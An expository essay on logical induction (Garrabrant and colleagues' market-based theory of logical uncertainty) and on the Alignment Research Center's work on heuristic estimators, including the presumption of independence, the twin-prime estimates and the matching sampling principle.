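Logical induction replaces de Finetti's single round of bets with a market that opens every day, forever. It has three parts:

- A deductive process lists theorems. By day n it has produced a finite set of sentences, Dₙ, which includes everything it produced earlier. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem that the Peano axioms prove in at most n characters.
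- A computable rule sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence on every day. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
- Traders buy and sell at those prices. A trader is a program that produces a strategy for each day n, and it counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

A trader exploits a market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits, where "efficient" means running in polynomial time. The choice of polynomial time is not crucial, according to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). A stricter limit on traders' running time would allow cruder prices that take less work to compute.

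Traders may react to today's prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale. Garrabrant and colleagues explain this rule with a sentence that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. At 49 cents it is true and worth buying, and at 50 cents it is false and worth selling. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling, it would do one or the other at every price. A trader who reacts continuously must do neither at some price in between.

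### Valuations that proofs remove

Most shares remain unsettled on any given day, so Garrabrant and colleagues calculate a trader's net worth under every valuation that obeys the truth tables and makes all the sentences in Dₙ true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all the valuations still allowed on each day, is bounded below but not above.

Suppose arithmetic proves φ ∨ ψ but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for a total of five dollars.

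| Trader's net worth | Both true | Only φ true | Only ψ true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the proof of φ ∨ ψ | +15 | +5 | +5 | −5 |
| After the proof | +15 | +5 | +5 | excluded |

The proof removes the last valuation, and the trader is then at least five dollars ahead. If it could keep buying at those prices, it would exploit the market, even though nobody will ever prove either sentence it bought. Under Weatherson's rule, where a ticket pays only once somebody establishes the sentence, the same shares would never pay anything. Logical induction therefore keeps classical valuations, and proofs only rule some of them out.

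The list is long at first because Garrabrant and colleagues treat simple equations and sentences that begin with "every" or "some" as single letters, much as Garber treated H ⊢ E. Valuations that make "1 + 1 = 3" true stay on the list until the theorems in Dₙ rule them out, and so do the ten digits that the bettor considered possible for the quadrillionth place of π. Dₙ and the truth tables determine this list exactly, whereas the list in Hacking's theory depends on what a particular person has ruled out.

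Peirce's law is different, since it is true under every valuation on the list from the first day. A trader who buys a share of it at 0.80 is certain to gain twenty cents, which de Finetti would have called a Dutch book. But if the price stays at 0.80 for a week and then rises to 1, a trader who buys one share a day gains only $1.40, which is bounded and so isn't exploitation. The criterion allows any finite number of mistakes, so the logic student can keep her 80 per cent while she finishes her truth table. The bettor can stay uncertain about π for this reason too, and also because the list still contains valuations for both parities.

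### How a machine could set the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their construction has five steps:

1. Take a single trader on day n. Because it reacts continuously, there are prices at which its trades that day gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars under any valuation. A program can find them by trying lists of fractions one after another. Over all days, the trader gains less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 dollar.
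2. List all efficient traders, by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and stopping the program when its time runs out.
3. Give each trader a budget of b dollars, for b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and scale down its trades so that it can't lose more than b under any valuation still on the list.
4. Combine them all into one large trader, in which the kth trader with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b). The members of this combination can't lose more than two dollars between them, so if any one of them exploits the market, the combination does too.
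5. Each day, set prices against the combination by the method of step 1. It never gains more than a dollar, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

### From the criterion to the theorems

The main theorems assume that the axioms are consistent and that the deductive process eventually removes exactly the valuations that conflict with them. Each proof shows that if the prices lacked some desirable property, an efficient trader could exploit them.

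The price of every sentence converges. If the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high. It would gain at least 20 cents each time, and would never have more than one share at risk.

The limits of the prices are also coherent. They give 1 to every theorem and 0 to every sentence that the axioms refute, and the limit for "A or B" is the sum of the limits for A and B when the two are incompatible. It follows from the geometry of de Finetti's theorem that the limits are weighted averages of the valuations that fit the axioms. Rosser's theorem implies that no machine can compute these limits for arithmetic, though a machine can compute the prices for any one day.

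If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price stays away from 0 and 1 in the limit. If the price instead fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, without spending more than a dollar in total. The trader's holding would grow without limit, and there would always be a valuation on the list under which every share was worth a dollar. Flaminio and colleagues assign a price of 0 to bets that nobody can settle, which this theorem rules out.

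A third theorem concerns sentences that are easy to write down but hard to prove. Take a program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, though arithmetic can't prove this in general. Let φₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Arithmetic can prove each φₙ separately by running the program on that input, and although the run may take far longer than n days, the price of φₙ on day n still approaches 1 as n grows. If the price kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, make a profit of at least five cents and start again. The theorem requires only that arithmetic proves every sentence in the sequence and that a program can write down the nth one in polynomial time.

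Garrabrant and colleagues compare such a market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one without a proof. In Garber's and Pettigrew's theories, by contrast, a person's list of cases restricts her opinions but past successes don't.

### Ten cents for a seven

The theory also gives a price for digits of π, under an assumption. If φₙ were the sentence "the nth digit of π is a 7", a program could compute the nth digit in polynomial time. Efficient traders would eventually know the answer on day n, and the prices would have to approach 1 for sevens and 0 for other digits. So Garrabrant and colleagues choose positions that grow much faster, using the Ackermann function. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is a number with too many digits to write out.

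The theorem is that if no efficient trader can predict these digits, the price of φₙ on day n approaches 10 cents. More precisely, the assumption is that whenever an efficient rule picks out infinitely many of the sentences, the proportion of true sentences among those it picks approaches one tenth. This includes rules that react continuously to the market's prices.

Suppose the price were 8 cents on infinitely many of those days. A trader could buy a share each time, spending $80 for every thousand shares and eventually collecting about $100, a gain of about two cents a share. If the price were 12 cents, the trader could sell instead and gain the same amount.

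The trader has to spread out its purchases because, until the process settles the digits, the list contains a valuation under which every open ticket loses. Buying a thousand tickets at once would put it $80 down under that valuation, and if it kept buying larger batches, its possible losses would have no limit. So it puts a small budget into open tickets, waits until proofs settle them, and buys again. The market never closes, so the trader can wait even if the proofs take astronomically long.

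The prices of the ten possible digits at the same position also come to add up to $1, because otherwise a trader could buy or sell one share of each for a sure gain. When the process settles the digit, one price goes to $1 and the other nine go to $0.

The assumption about the digits is plausible but unproven. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the even spread of π's digits as an example of something that seems to result from a lack of structure, which is hard to prove. If an efficient rule could find sevens at a higher rate, the prices would have to reflect it.

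Good prices can look wrong for a long time when many sentences share the same answer. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where every sentence in a block is true if a certain remote digit of π is even. If the digit is unpredictable, fifty cents is the right price for each sentence. But if the digit for a block of a billion turns out to be even, the market will have sold a billion winning shares at half their value. A stronger version of the theorem covers this case, because it only requires the frequency to settle among sentences far enough apart that the answer to one is available before the market prices the next.

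### No guarantee for today

None of these theorems determines what the bettor should pay for a ticket on one digit of π, because they all concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices on finitely many days are replaced with any other computable prices, such as 0 for every ticket on the 23rd day. A market could also sell the ticket that pays if the quadrillionth digit is odd for 97 cents until someone computed the digit, however long that took. So no finite record of prices can violate the logical induction criterion, however foolish the prices are.

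No program can calculate how fast a market's prices converge, even if a defender is right that nobody would run a market with deliberately ruined prices and that the prices in a natural one should converge reasonably fast. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin, such as one cent, and name a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of a dollar if the sentence is provable. We could then search for a proof while checking the prices after the named days for smaller and smaller margins. If the sentence is provable, we eventually find the proof. If it isn't, its price has a limit below a dollar, so we eventually see a price that is too low and know that there is no proof. We could therefore decide whether any given sentence is provable in arithmetic, which no program can do.

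The construction also searches through lists of fractions by brute force and runs more and more traders. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It provides no way to choose which questions to work on, so it leaves open Savage's question of whether a computation is worth the effort.

The logician Haim Gaifman proposed the further requirement that someone who sees more and more cases of a universal claim confirmed should approach certainty in it. No computable method can meet this requirement while its probabilities also become coherent in the limit. If arithmetic can't prove a universal claim, a logical inductor's price for it stays below a dollar however many cases it has checked. This doesn't seem a great loss, since the Mertens conjecture held for the first 10¹⁶ cases and is false.

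### Guessing from the structure of a problem

A rival approach starts from the reasons for expecting a statement to be true. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) builds on a rule that the mathematician Terence Tao stated in 2012. If we know the probabilities of A and B but nothing about how A and B are related, we multiply the two probabilities to estimate the probability of A ∧ B. We revise the estimate if someone finds a connection.

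Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, we expect about 6,200 such pairs below a million, as Cramér's model did for neighbouring numbers. We can then correct the estimate for the connections we notice:

- If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime.
- For a third of all x, neither x nor x + 2 is a multiple of 3. Independence would give ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9, so we multiply the estimate by ¾.
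- The same reasoning for 5 gives a factor of 15/16, and larger primes give factors even closer to 1.

The corrections for all the odd primes multiply to about 0.66, so the total correction is 2 × 0.66, or 1.32. The new estimate is about 8,200 pairs, and the actual number is 8,169.

The same method predicts infinitely many twin primes with probability 1. It would also have predicted infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, again with probability 1, though 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues accept this, and say that their probabilities measure how far the answer might differ from the estimate by chance, leaving out the possibility that someone finds a new connection. A bettor therefore shouldn't pay a full dollar for a ticket on the twin prime conjecture just because the method gives it probability 1. She also needs to estimate how often such arguments overlook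 something, which a logical inductor could learn from the arguments' past record.

The method also handles questions that have no long history of similar cases. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that turns a string of bits into a string of 256 bits. Its definition determines whether any 256-bit input produces all zeros, but nobody could check all 2²⁵⁶ inputs. If each output is like 256 independent coin tosses, each input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros, and the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent.

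Christiano and colleagues want a program that makes such estimates in general. A proof checker receives a statement and a proof, and gives no verdict if the proof fails. Their heuristic estimator would receive a quantity and any number of arguments, and would always return a best guess. They list six properties it should have:

1. Its estimate of a known constant is that constant.
2. Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
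3. If someone proves that a quantity is at least 0, a matching argument keeps the estimate at 0 or above.
4. Irrelevant arguments don't change an estimate.
5. Neither does repeating arguments or changing their order.
6. Without a reason to think two quantities related, its estimate of their product is the product of its estimates.

They knew of no estimator with all six. One simple candidate accepts proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint. Suppose that A and B are each 0 or 1, and that nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) is 1, but the midpoint rule gives each of them ½, for a total of 2. De Finetti's opponent could sell all four tickets for two dollars to someone using these prices and pay out only one dollar.

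Christiano and colleagues expect that a valid argument can sometimes move even a good estimator's estimate further from the truth before it improves. For instance, the argument may reveal only one of two connections that cancel out.

### Can an argument match a random sample?

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes a clearer standard of success, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. For example, if its estimates near 10 were too low on average, it should have raised them. This resembles the requirement that no trader can profit from a pattern in the prices. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* reports that the first attempt to define this standard for estimators precisely ran into difficulties even in simple cases, such as estimating the product of several normally distributed variables. The researchers left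 open what the right definition is.

*Competing with sampling* describes a more practical test that the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, adopted in 2025. One way to estimate a program's average output is to run it on randomly chosen inputs. The centre's "matching sampling principle" is that, given a short explanation of the program's structure, an estimator that reasons from that structure can be at least as accurate as sampling in the same amount of time. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents this principle as a conjecture.

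The two ways of estimating can disagree. Suppose a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for a program's average output, but the output is 1 on each of a hundred inputs checked. A statistician would conclude that it is probably 1 on nearly all inputs. The centre's estimator would count only the hundred and treat the rest as 0 until it was given an argument connecting them. The centre accepts this because it believes that if the program always outputs 1, there is a short explanation of why.

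In one example, a program reads 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, though a simple argument gives an estimate of 50 per cent. Random sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If an explanation shows that only the first ten bits affect the output, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer.

Under the first version of the principle, an "explanation" could just state the answer. To close this loophole, the centre requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same program. By the end of the year it had methods that matched sampling for several problems with random components. One of these problems was to estimate what share of all directions in space lie on the chosen side of every plane in a set of random planes.

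The Alignment Research Center hopes to use such estimates on neural networks, because the outcomes it worries about may be too rare for random tests to find. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, estimating its probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each one separately, using about three million runs in total. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour is acceptably small.

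Trained networks are harder than random ones, because training can create connections that no simple independence assumption captures. The centre reported substantial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained, but not a full solution. It also has no formal definition of reasoning from structure, only the rough test that the method avoids random sampling.
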